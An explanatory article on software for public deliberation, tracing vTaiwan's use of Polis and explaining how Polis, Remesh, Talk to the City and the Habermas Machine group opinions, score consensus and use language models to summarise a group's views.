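# AI tools for public deliberation, from Polis to the Habermas Machine

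## What deliberation software does, and how Taiwan used it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and weigh other views before a group judges or decides. Moscrop (2025) writes in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* that participants meet as moral equals and stay open to changing their minds. The best-known formal setting is the citizens' assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot to mirror the population study an issue and make recommendations. Austria held one on climate policy over six weekends in 2022. Such an assembly has room for perhaps a hundred people, and since about 2012 programmers and researchers have been writing software to include more people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reports that the Austrian organisers used one such platform, Polis, for five online conversations that ran alongside the assembly and fed into it.

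James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the problem of size as a trilemma. The three democratic goals are mass participation, political equality (everyone's views count the same) and deliberation, and he argues that familiar institutions that secure any two tend to lose the third.

Fishkin's method, the Deliberative Poll, combines equality and deliberation but lacks mass participation. In 2011 it brought together a random sample of Japanese citizens to discuss a move to privately funded pensions. Support among them fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% after, but other citizens had taken no part and had no reason to change their minds. Open public meetings combine deliberation with participation but sacrifice equality, because the people who turn up are those with time and strong feelings. A national election gives everyone an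 equal vote, but few voters have much incentive to study the issues because one vote among millions decides almost nothing. Fishkin thinks the trilemma can be overcome. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a paid national holiday for small-group discussion, and he now looks to automated moderators to reduce its cost.

Software can take over five of the jobs that make deliberation slow: collecting views, choosing which ones each person sees, grouping people or ideas, summarising, and drafting text for the group. The four tools in the table divide these jobs differently.

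| Tool | What participants supply | Jobs it does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Short statements, and votes on other people's | Collecting, choosing what each person sees, grouping people | A map of opinion groups, and the statements that all of them support |
| Remesh | Short answers, and votes on other people's | Collecting, choosing what each person sees | Estimates of how widely people share each answer |
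| Talk to the City | Free text, often gathered elsewhere | Grouping ideas, summarising | Topics with labels and summaries |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions, rankings and criticisms | Collecting, drafting | A paragraph meant to express common ground |

Participants do not talk to one another directly in any of the four tools. Anyone who wants conversation has to organize it outside the tool, and Taiwan's vTaiwan process is the longest-running attempt to do so.

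### vTaiwan as a process

In the spring of 2014, students and activists of the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. According to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), the government had little public trust after a run of scandals and turned to the protesters for help. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, went to a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteer programmers and self-described civic hackers, and asked for a platform where citizens could discuss laws before officials drafted them. That date fits with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues' *vTaiwan* (2018), which says the platform launched in 2014, but Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* places the visit in 2015.

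Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped live-stream the occupation, worked on both sides of this arrangement. Tang reports becoming a young "reverse mentor" to the cabinet at the end of 2014. Tang helped run vTaiwan's consultations in that role and joined the government itself in 2016, as digital minister under the new president, Tsai Ing-wen.

g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. First, someone proposes an issue that a ministry is willing to take responsibility for. In the second stage, when Polis is used, the organisers publish background material and gather views online. The people with most at stake then meet face to face in a live-streamed meeting, with the online results as their agenda. Finally, officials turn what the participants agreed on into a bill or a regulation.

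vTaiwan did not use Polis in its first case, a consultation on a new legal form for small companies that opened in February 2015. The consultation drew about 200 suggestions and some 2,000 viewers, but only about 20 people contributed face to face. The resulting position became law within months. The process worked because every domestic party took part, so neither the press nor parliament could dismiss the consensus. Tang said the existing process did not work with Uber.

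### The Uber consultation of 2015

UberX let drivers without a professional licence carry paying passengers in their own cars. Taiwan's transport ministry considered this illegal, and taxi drivers were furious. From mid-July to 15 August 2015, vTaiwan asked the public on Polis whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car-hire firms. Participants voted agree, disagree or pass on short statements and could add their own, but they could not reply to anyone.

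Sources differ on how many people took part. The project's page gives more than 4,000, and Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000. Using the voting data, Moats and Tseng find 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. The larger figures may include people who looked but did not vote.

Moats and Tseng also had the groupings recomputed for each day. On the first day of voting, the software sorted participants into four opinion groups of people who had voted alike. On the second day there were three, and by the third only two, which the developers of Polis later described as pro-Uber and anti-Uber. Moats and Tseng are not convinced that the public was so neatly split. The question invited a yes or a no, and many statements drew support from both groups. However, their own network maps leave out "disagree" votes, which they admit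 could make the division look milder than it was.

The usual account is that the groups converged over the following weeks. Members of each group, looking for wider support, began to write statements on matters such as safety and insurance, and by the end seven statements had almost universal approval, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Tang's account was similar. In the translated excerpts from Tang's 2016 post in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, one group first demands that Taipei cancel Uber's company registration, then, a week later, softens this to a demand that the ministry act against unlicensed vehicles.

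Some of that common ground was there before the voting started. On 30 June, two weeks ahead, the moderator entered ten seed statements, which the convener (the body running the consultation) writes before participants arrive. They included proposals that Uber should pay tax where it operates, that its drivers should have insurance, that its cars should be clearly marked, and that drivers should be free to work for several companies. Tang later summed up the consensus as tax, visible registration and insurance. The freedom to join several fleets was one of the seven points that MIT Technology Review reported. Even the "softened" demand for action against unlicensed vehicles closely matches a seed statement. Participants did approve these points, and they wrote other popular statements themselves, but to a fair extent they were selecting items acceptable to both sides from an agenda that the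 moderator had partly written.

Uber published its own analysis of the data, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*. The company had an obvious interest, but the figures are useful because they show how many people voted on each statement. Of the 555 people who voted on whether UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance, 92% agreed. Of the 233 who voted on another statement, that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve the oversight of taxis, 95% agreed. The "near-universal" agreement therefore came from a few hundred people per statement, well under half of those taking part. The original disagreement also remained. Among people who had used Uber, 81% thought its existing protections were enough for the service to go ahead, compared with 34% of those who had not.

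The live-streamed meeting followed on 27 August, with Tang as one of the moderators. By Tang's count, 1,875 people attended, most of them presumably online. Shareable reports that Uber offered to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register, and to go over its insurance with the ministry. It also reports that the taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms, and that the largest taxi company promised better service in return for prices that could move with demand. In May 2016 the government promised to ratify the points of consensus. The first, as Tang described it, was that private cars dispatched through an app would be legal and need not be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. The second called for support for cooperative platforms in poorly served areas, but did not settle how to pay for them.

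Uber did not comply at first. Fines on its drivers were rising in 2016, and in a July interview published on archive.tw, Tang doubted that any one of the government's three tactics for moving UberX drivers into legal services would work alone, since the app could keep running without a local company. By December, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2016), the ministry was still demanding that Uber accept regulation and pay tax and insurance, roughly what the consultation had agreed sixteen months earlier. Parliament then raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned in April, working through licensed car-rental firms. A 2019 rule, the "Uber clause", restricted that arrangement too, and a commentator in the Taipei Times (2019) complained that it put business interests ahead of passengers. According to Tang, Uber now operates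 as a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut the meter, while taxis may use other colours and charge more at busy times.

The law's content ended up close to the consensus. The consultation can take some credit for the terms and for getting hostile parties to state them in public, but Uber complied because of heavy fines.

### What became of the process

g0v reported that 26 cases had gone through vTaiwan by the end of February 2018 and that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action", a phrase its page does not define. The claim had grown by 2025, when *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann) credited vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation.

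A vTaiwan case could produce recommendations and still not change the law. In March 2016 about 450 citizens discussed online alcohol sales, an issue on which merchants and child-protection groups had been deadlocked for years. Within weeks they recommended limiting sales to a few approved sellers, with payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores, and by late April a bill was on its way to parliament. Then the new administration withdrew every pending bill, and this one never returned. MIT Technology Review, which reported the case, found that the government had no duty to heed vTaiwan's results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up the platform, called it "a tiger without teeth". C.L. Kao, one of g0v's founders, worried about "openwashing", a show of transparency with nothing behind it. Both had a stake in the project's success, which makes their criticism more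 telling. Some admirers have described the process as binding because officials promised either to adopt each point or to explain why they could not. That promise may have held in particular cases, but the alcohol bill shows that it meant little after a change of government.

Meanwhile, the government adopted the method itself. Join, a government petition platform that Tang oversaw, had nearly five million users by 2018, compared with about 200,000 people who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. Participating agencies must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. Tang told the governance scholar Beth Noveck that a network of civil servants modelled on vTaiwan had handled 60 cases by January 2020 (transcript at archive.tw, 2020).

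vTaiwan itself shrank. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, which relies on the organisers' own account, describes a group of five to seven active volunteers without direct government support, whose events draw about 50 people. They have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. They do report that some of their findings reached the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on Taiwan's draft AI law.

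Those findings came from an event that Yang and Bachmann helped to design and then studied. In December 2024, 104 people voted on Polis about how Taiwan should regulate AI. Then 44 self-selected participants met in Taipei to discuss the five statements that had most divided the online voters. They voted on each statement, heard from people with different views, and voted again, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2. On whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53% changed their answer, the spread of opinion narrowed by a quarter, and the average drifted towards disagreement. Only 30% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and opinion stayed almost as divided as before.

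These shifts occurred in a small, self-selected group with no comparison group, and some participants may have followed the majority because they could see the results in real time. Still, the shifts suggest a sensible division of labour, in which Polis identifies disagreements and people work on them in person.

### Two consultations on AI itself

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways for the public to influence AI. One team brought together vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, the research group behind Talk to the City. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's chain of consultations, in which the results of one set the agenda for the next. The international, youth and Taiwanese cohorts totalled 1,067 people, of whom a little over 700 joined the online consultations. The team recruited through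 networks and newsletters, which skewed participation. In the international cohort, about half worked in or around AI, 52% came from the United Kingdom and roughly 65% were men.

The first round asked an open question about priorities for governing AI. Of 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement and 171 at least 90%. Participants agreed so widely that Polis's map showed little grouping among them, so the team used Talk to the City to sort the statements by subject instead. The second round asked a harder question, whether an AI's answers on matters such as women's rights should change with local law and culture. Only 2 of the youth cohort's 51 statements reached 70%, and none reached 90%. In the Taiwanese cohort, 43 of 75 statements reached 70%, but only 2 reached 90%. Anyone who offers such a consensus as policy guidance ought to say how specific the question was. The results went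 to OpenAI as advice, and Devine and colleagues concede that, unlike vTaiwan at its best, their pilot had no body ready to make a decision at the end of the process.

Anthropic did act on its results, at least in an experiment. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it used Polis to write a "constitution", the list of principles against which a model judges its own answers during Constitutional AI training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region except that all had some familiarity with generative AI. They started the conversation with 21 seed statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then cut the list to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not carry out, such as having the AI report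 illegal activity. From these, the team selected the statements with the most support across both opinion groups until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, with the public's version putting more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and matched the other in language and mathematics. The paper's reporting on harmlessness is inconsistent. The abstract describes the models as equivalent, but human raters put Anthropic's version 22 points ahead on a scale built from head-to-head choices, a gap that just reached statistical significance.

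Whether the public's model follows the public's principles is less clear. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of it, and *C3AI (2025)* noted a year later that how far such models follow any given principle was still unexamined. The participants also deliberated little, since they voted alone and never heard one another's reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* also objects that the procedure amounts to a kind of majority rule. That objection is only partly fair, because the team ranked statements by multiplying the shares of each opinion group likely to agree. With two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, a statement needed the support of nearly three quarters of each. A minority could therefore block a principle, but only if it was large and cohesive enough for the software to identify it as a group.

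## How Polis and Remesh turn votes into a map of opinion

Only the groups that Polis identifies can block a statement, so how it forms them matters a lot. It uses votes alone and does no language processing. The developers' own account of the method, *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), notes that the same algorithm could handle pictures or sound.

### From votes to opinion groups

The convener writes a short prompt and some seed statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters, and Polis automatically counts the author as agreeing. If the convener turns on strict moderation, nobody else sees a new statement until the convener approves it. Otherwise the statement appears immediately, and the convener can remove it later. Polis does not tell authors what happened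 to their statements.

Nobody can reply to a statement. Tang told MIT Technology Review that this takes away much of the motivation for trolling. Small and colleagues add that threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic, and that vTaiwan's organisers wanted to spend less time moderating nested arguments. Standalone statements also have a technical benefit, because they make sense to any participant at any point in the conversation. PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, a 2019 text from Tang's office in the Taiwanese government, says that the map of opinion gives people an incentive to write statements that attract wider support.

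These are reasonable arguments, but the developers report no comparison with a threaded forum, and the lack of replies has a drawback. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that tools built on short statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views. The point is fair, though several of them built the Habermas Machine and so have a competing approach to promote.

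Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is 1, a disagree vote −1 and a pass 0. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports an average of 10.57 votes per participant on the Uber conversation's 197 statements, or about 5%. Moats and Tseng's counts imply about 27 votes each, or 14%. The lower average probably includes people who opened the page and never voted. Polis fills each empty cell with that statement's average vote and drops most participants who voted fewer than seven times.

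After moderation and these exclusions, the Uber conversation had 98 statements and 1,238 participants, so each participant was a point in a space of 98 dimensions. Principal component analysis reduces the dimensions to two so that the points can be plotted. It finds the line along which participants differ most, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. A person's positions along the two lines become their coordinates on the map. Here the first line accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Some of that was probably noise, but two people who are close together on the map can still disagree about a good deal.

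Filling the gaps with averages also pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's coordinates by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they otherwise would. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

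An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into opinion groups. It places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Polis switches to a new number only after that number has scored best four times in a row, so the display doesn't flicker as votes arrive.

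Finally, Polis produces a report that lists the statements most typical of each group. Polis finds these by comparing how likely members and non-members are to agree with each statement, allowing for the number of votes. The report also lets the convener rank statements by group-informed consensus.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Anthropic's team ranked statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each group:

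score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. Suppose group A has 60 voters and group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 54 of 60 | 4 of 20 | 72.5% | 55/62 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
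| Y | 42 of 60 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 43/62 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Y ranks well above X, although two more people agreed with X. Group B has a third as many members as group A, but its agreement has the same weight in the product. This is deliberate because even one small group united against a statement should be able to keep that statement's score low, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis.

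According to the same page, scores can vary a lot with the choice of groups. If the 80 people had divided along some other line, with X's opponents spread evenly across both groups, X would have come out ahead. Scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 when there are two groups and 0.24 when there are four, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

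Connor (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Computing Consensus*. Drawing on press coverage of Polis and its developers' public discussions, Connor argues that the developers have redefined consensus from something people reach by talking to a pattern that a computer makes visible. The formula supports this argument, since Y can rank first without anyone in group A knowing what group B thinks. That matters less when a meeting follows, as in vTaiwan, than when the score is the only evidence that people have settled something.

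### How developers and conveners affect the map

Lodewijk Gelauff, a researcher affiliated with Fishkin's lab at Stanford, found usable data from 271 Polis conversations. *It Takes Three to Converse* analyses the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clean record of a single event. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements.

Polis reported two opinion groups in 75% of the conversations for which a number was available, and three in most of the rest. These counts partly reflect how the software works, not only how divided the public is. Polis chooses among two to five groups using the silhouette coefficient, which is undefined for a single group, so it cannot report that a public is undivided. The count also depends on earlier results, because Polis starts from its previous map and groups each time new votes arrive. The exported data include only the last state. When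 Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9, and neither number is necessarily the right one.

The order in which people see statements matters as well. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that Polis gives priority to statements that help to place people on the map, seem likely to build consensus, or are new, and holds back those that many people pass on. The formula is:

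priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the smoothed shares of agree and pass votes, S is the number of votes so far, and E is the statement's "extremity", which is high when the statement separates people on the map. The last term favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1. A statement's chance of coming up next is proportional to its priority.

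This formula favors agreement over disagreement. After ten votes, a statement with which everyone agreed has 121 times the priority of one with which everyone disagreed, if their extremity is the same. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961 to 1. Statements that divide people are penalized much less. After ten votes, a unanimously supported statement has only about 3.4 times the priority of an evenly split one with the same extremity, and higher extremity can make up the difference. The statements Polis holds back are therefore mostly those that nearly everyone rejects, although these are also points of consensus that a policymaker might want to know about.

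A handful of confused or bored early voters can also keep others from seeing a statement by passing on it. If the first five voters all pass, the statement gets less than a thousandth of the priority it would have had if they had all agreed, other things equal.

Before January 2018, including during the Uber consultation, Polis instead gave every statement an equal chance of being shown. A bug brought that back from March 2025 to July 2026. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment to see how much of the agreement in Polis comes from the routing.

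Conveners also influence the conversation through the seed statements they write before voting begins. They wrote a median of 23, which made up 18% of the median conversation's final list. Of these seeds, 70% won majority agreement, compared with 84% of the participants' statements that moderators approved, though that screening may have inflated the second figure. The Uber consultation, where seeds supplied much of the common ground, may therefore not be typical.

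In the conversations that Gelauff could classify, conveners rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements participants submitted. Large conversations account for much of that total. The median rejection rate was 30% in open-ended conversations, which had more statements than most people could get through, and 14% in those where participants tended to reach the end of the list. Rejected statements that had already collected ten or more votes drew more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement. This is some evidence that conveners were removing unclear or irrelevant material rather than dissent, though the comparison cannot include statements that a moderator rejected before anyone voted.

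Most participants visit only once. The median first visit lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes. Only 8.5% of people returned after a break of an hour or more, though Polis identifies people by browser cookie and may count some returning visitors as new. This makes it less likely that opposing camps in a typical conversation gradually persuade each other. More often, later participants vote on statements that earlier ones never saw.

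The evidence is observational. Gelauff could not vary the settings, so links between a convener's choices and participants' behaviour may have other causes. The sample is also not random. It contains only conversations whose data were public and findable, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119.

If the groups are this sensitive to the software, one option is to summarise a conversation without them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* uses justified representation, a standard from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules. Suppose 80 people vote and the summary has room for four statements. In any set of 20 people who all agree with the same statement, at least one must agree with something in the summary. This protects minorities of at least that size wherever they sit on the map, whereas ranking statements by total agreement would let a cohesive 51% fill the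 whole summary.

Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a master's thesis at MIT, compared three ways of summarising a deliberation in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well a summary represented their concerns. The summaries came from Polis's method, a social-choice algorithm, and an algorithm that tries to keep the statements within each perspective consistent. The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's, though Venkat thinks the method needs more theoretical work before anyone uses it in practice. The trial measured whether people felt represented, not whether the summaries were accurate, but it is still direct evidence against treating Polis's summary as the default.

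### Remesh and the votes nobody cast

Remesh works more like an interview with a crowd, in which a moderator sends everyone messages, polls and open questions. After each open question, participants write an answer, vote agree or disagree on some of the other answers, and choose the answer they prefer in each pair they are shown. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh draws these answers uniformly at random, so an unpopular answer is as likely to be voted on as a popular one. In a live session, the cycle takes a few minutes. Each person then sees what share of the group agrees with their answer, along with a range of other people's answers.

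With hundreds of participants, each person can vote on only a small fraction of the answers. Polis fills each missing vote with the statement's average, while Remesh predicts how that person would have voted. Remesh trains a model on the votes people cast, combining a language model with collaborative filtering, which film services use to guess what a viewer will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. It then uses the actual and predicted votes to estimate how much the whole group and each demographic segment, such as women or people under 34, agree with every answer.

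A model predicts most of the votes behind such a percentage. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes using Remesh to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three runs involved at least 1,500 Americans, who wrote about 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes, or around 20 votes per answer. Since each dialogue had 250 people or more, the model must have predicted over nine tenths of the votes on a typical answer.

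One of the paper's examples suggests some caution about these estimates. On a question about vaccines, Remesh estimated 55% agreement both with giving people all the available information and with avoiding the topic, so at least a tenth of the participants must have counted as agreeing with both. They may really have agreed with both, since people often agree with whatever sounds sensible, or the model's guesses may drift towards the middle.

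The final results come from direct votes, not these estimates. Konya and colleagues used the estimates to select answers with broad support, had GPT-4 turn them into draft clauses, and revised the drafts with experts and a second public dialogue. They then asked a representative sample of 1,000 people to vote on the finished policy. Support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts, and was at least 70% in every demographic group. At least 72% of each political group (Democrats, Republicans and independents) supported the vaccine guidelines. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

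These numbers are good for a divisive subject, but nobody voted on a rival policy, and some clauses were hard to oppose, such as a recommendation to expand and update the policy regularly. The organisers also chose which draft clauses to keep and recruited the experts through their own networks. Konya works for Remesh. The paper acknowledges that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the process.

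To find common ground, the team ranked answers by max-min agreement, the level of agreement in whichever group agrees least. This can give a different result from Polis's score. Take a statement that all 60 members of group A support but that splits group B ten to ten. Its group-informed consensus is about 0.49, slightly above Y's 0.47, because strong support in one group offsets weaker support in the other. Under max-min agreement it scores 50%, well below Y's 70%. Max-min agreement is the stricter test, but a single wrong prediction about a small group can push a good statement far down the ranking.

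*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders where that risk came up. The United Nations had already run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, some to support peace negotiations. This project, run in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, involved over 100 people from civil society groups between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues, because mistrust was too deep for them to start together. A joint dialogue followed. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side, and max-min agreement meant that the larger side could not simply outvote the smaller one.

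To avoid losing statements to bad predictions, the team added a second test, borrowed from Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to decide which reader-written corrections to show. It models each vote as

predicted vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

where μ is the general tendency to agree, iₚ is how readily the person agrees with things, and iₛ is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The last term is the match between the person's leaning and the statement's slant. The team kept statements with high appeal and little slant, along with those that passed the max-min test. This model has a weakness similar to Polis's minimum of two groups. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) suspects that fitting hidden factors of this sort can produce a polarised picture even when the votes themselves are not polarised.

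GPT-4 models then merged duplicates and wrote clean versions that kept the participants' own phrases. Human experts reviewed these versions, and the participants voted again. The process ended with five statements addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each with at least 84% support on every side. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study with little room for controlled comparison, so it cannot show whether the software did better than a skilled human mediator would have. The participants already worked for peace, so the 84% is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general would accept.

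## How language models write for a group in Talk to the City and the Habermas Machine

In the peacebuilders' project, GPT-4 worked from answers that participants had already voted on. Talk to the City depends much more on a language model because its input is free text, often without votes to show which parts matter.

### From free text to a report

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes how Talk to the City turns a group's answers into a report. A trade union, for example, might ask its members how to improve their working conditions and get several hundred paragraphs back. The convener uploads the answers as a spreadsheet, and a language model (GPT-4 by default) extracts claims from them, sorts the claims into topics and subtopics, merges duplicates and summarizes each topic. It also suggests why different groups of respondents disagree. Readers of the report can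 open a topic, pick a claim and see the quotations behind it. When the answers come from recorded interviews, the claims can link to the video, as in a Michigan project that the institute's *Talk to the City* page describes. Processing about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost under $10.

The model can make mistakes at every step. When extracting claims, it may invent an opinion, overstate a hesitant one or omit one. Merging claims can remove a qualification. For example, "build more cycle lanes" and "build more cycle lanes, but keep them off the high street" could easily become one claim. The model may also sort a claim under the wrong heading, or summarize it in words that the respondents would not use, as when it wrote "convict" in the Michigan project, which interviewed formerly incarcerated people.

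The links are a good way to catch invented claims, because anyone can compare a claim with the quotation behind it. They are less useful for catching omissions, since an opinion that the model never extracted does not appear in the report. To find it, readers would have to go through the original answers, which the tool is meant to spare them.

The institute's own evaluation found low error rates, but it too covered only what the model extracted. Of 529 claims from the Michigan interviews, reviewers flagged 26 (4.91%) as inaccurate or misfiled, or removed them. After corrections, the number removed was 15. Across its reports, the institute found that up to 10% of the extracted opinions repeated others or were filed under the wrong topic. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

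The convener can also edit the model's instructions, for example to set the number of topics, propose the main themes or decide how readily to merge similar claims. Two conveners could therefore get noticeably different reports from the same answers.

### Summaries of Polis votes

In *Opportunities and Risks for LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small and other developers of Polis considered adding language models to their tool. Later researchers have cited the paper both as evidence that models can summarise a Polis conversation well and as a warning that they may favour the majority.

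Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has since built Sensemaker, which combines a model's summaries with Polis's vote counts. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the model identifies topics and sorts the statements into them, and it sorts a statement the same way in about 90% of repeat runs. Sensemaker then finds common ground and disagreement from the votes alone, ignoring any statement with fewer than 20 votes. The model summarises the selected statements and cites each one, so that readers can check the wording and the votes.

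The model finds the report's "themes" in what people wrote, without looking at the votes. The overview at the top draws on these themes, not on the sections about agreement, and highlights the five subtopics with the most statements. An official who reads only the overview won't learn what people agreed on.

Sensemaker had its first large public test in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. The county expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050 and wanted residents' ideas for a long-term plan. The conversation ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Nearly 8,000 people submitted 3,940 ideas on Polis and cast more than a million votes, or at least 125 each on average. PBS's *How a Kentucky Community Is Using AI* puts turnout at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents,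 but the conversation was open to the whole county, so turnout would be closer to 5%.

Sensemaker's report divided the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* claims results in "minutes rather than months", while Apolitical thinks a team working by hand would have needed days or weeks. Either way, the later stages took much longer. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how eight groups of volunteers reviewed the results, combined them with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The county received a list of nine priorities in April 2026, thirteen months after the voting closed. Because the plan blends the residents' ideas with the volunteers', it is hard to tell how much difference the consultation made.

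A more systematic test supports the worry about majorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 300 Americans to answer each of ten questions and had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise the answers. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion. The study then collected 1,000 answers to each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on tariff policy, but was only about 0.02 for one on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were 0.07 apart in overall quality. The scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so the size of the gap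 is uncertain, but its direction was consistent.

### One round with the Habermas Machine

A report organized by topic can leave opposing views side by side, but the Habermas Machine has to produce one paragraph, called a group statement, that the whole group can endorse. Google DeepMind named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system uses caucus mediation, in which each person communicates privately with the mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the method.

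Five people each have five minutes to write 10 to 200 words giving their opinion and reasons on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes 16 candidate group statements. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

Sixteen paragraphs are too many to ask people to compare, so a second, much smaller model predicts how they would rank them. This personalised reward model takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement and gives a score, r, for how much that person would endorse it. Its training data were real rankings from earlier groups, split into pairs. For any two statements A and B, it learns scores that fit the formula

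probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Ranking the 16 scores produces a predicted ballot for each person.

The machine counts these ballots with the Schulze method, a social choice rule, meaning a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one collective ranking or winner. Suppose that only three candidates are left and the five predicted ballots are:

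| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |
| 1 | Y | X | Z |

Only one of the five people ranks Y first, the fewest for any statement. If only first choices counted, X and Z would tie. If the last-placed statement were eliminated and its ballot transferred, X would beat Z by 3 to 2. The Schulze method instead compares every pair. Y beats X by 3 to 2 because both of Z's supporters prefer Y to X, and it beats Z by 3 to 2 because both of X's supporters prefer Y to Z. Y wins because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

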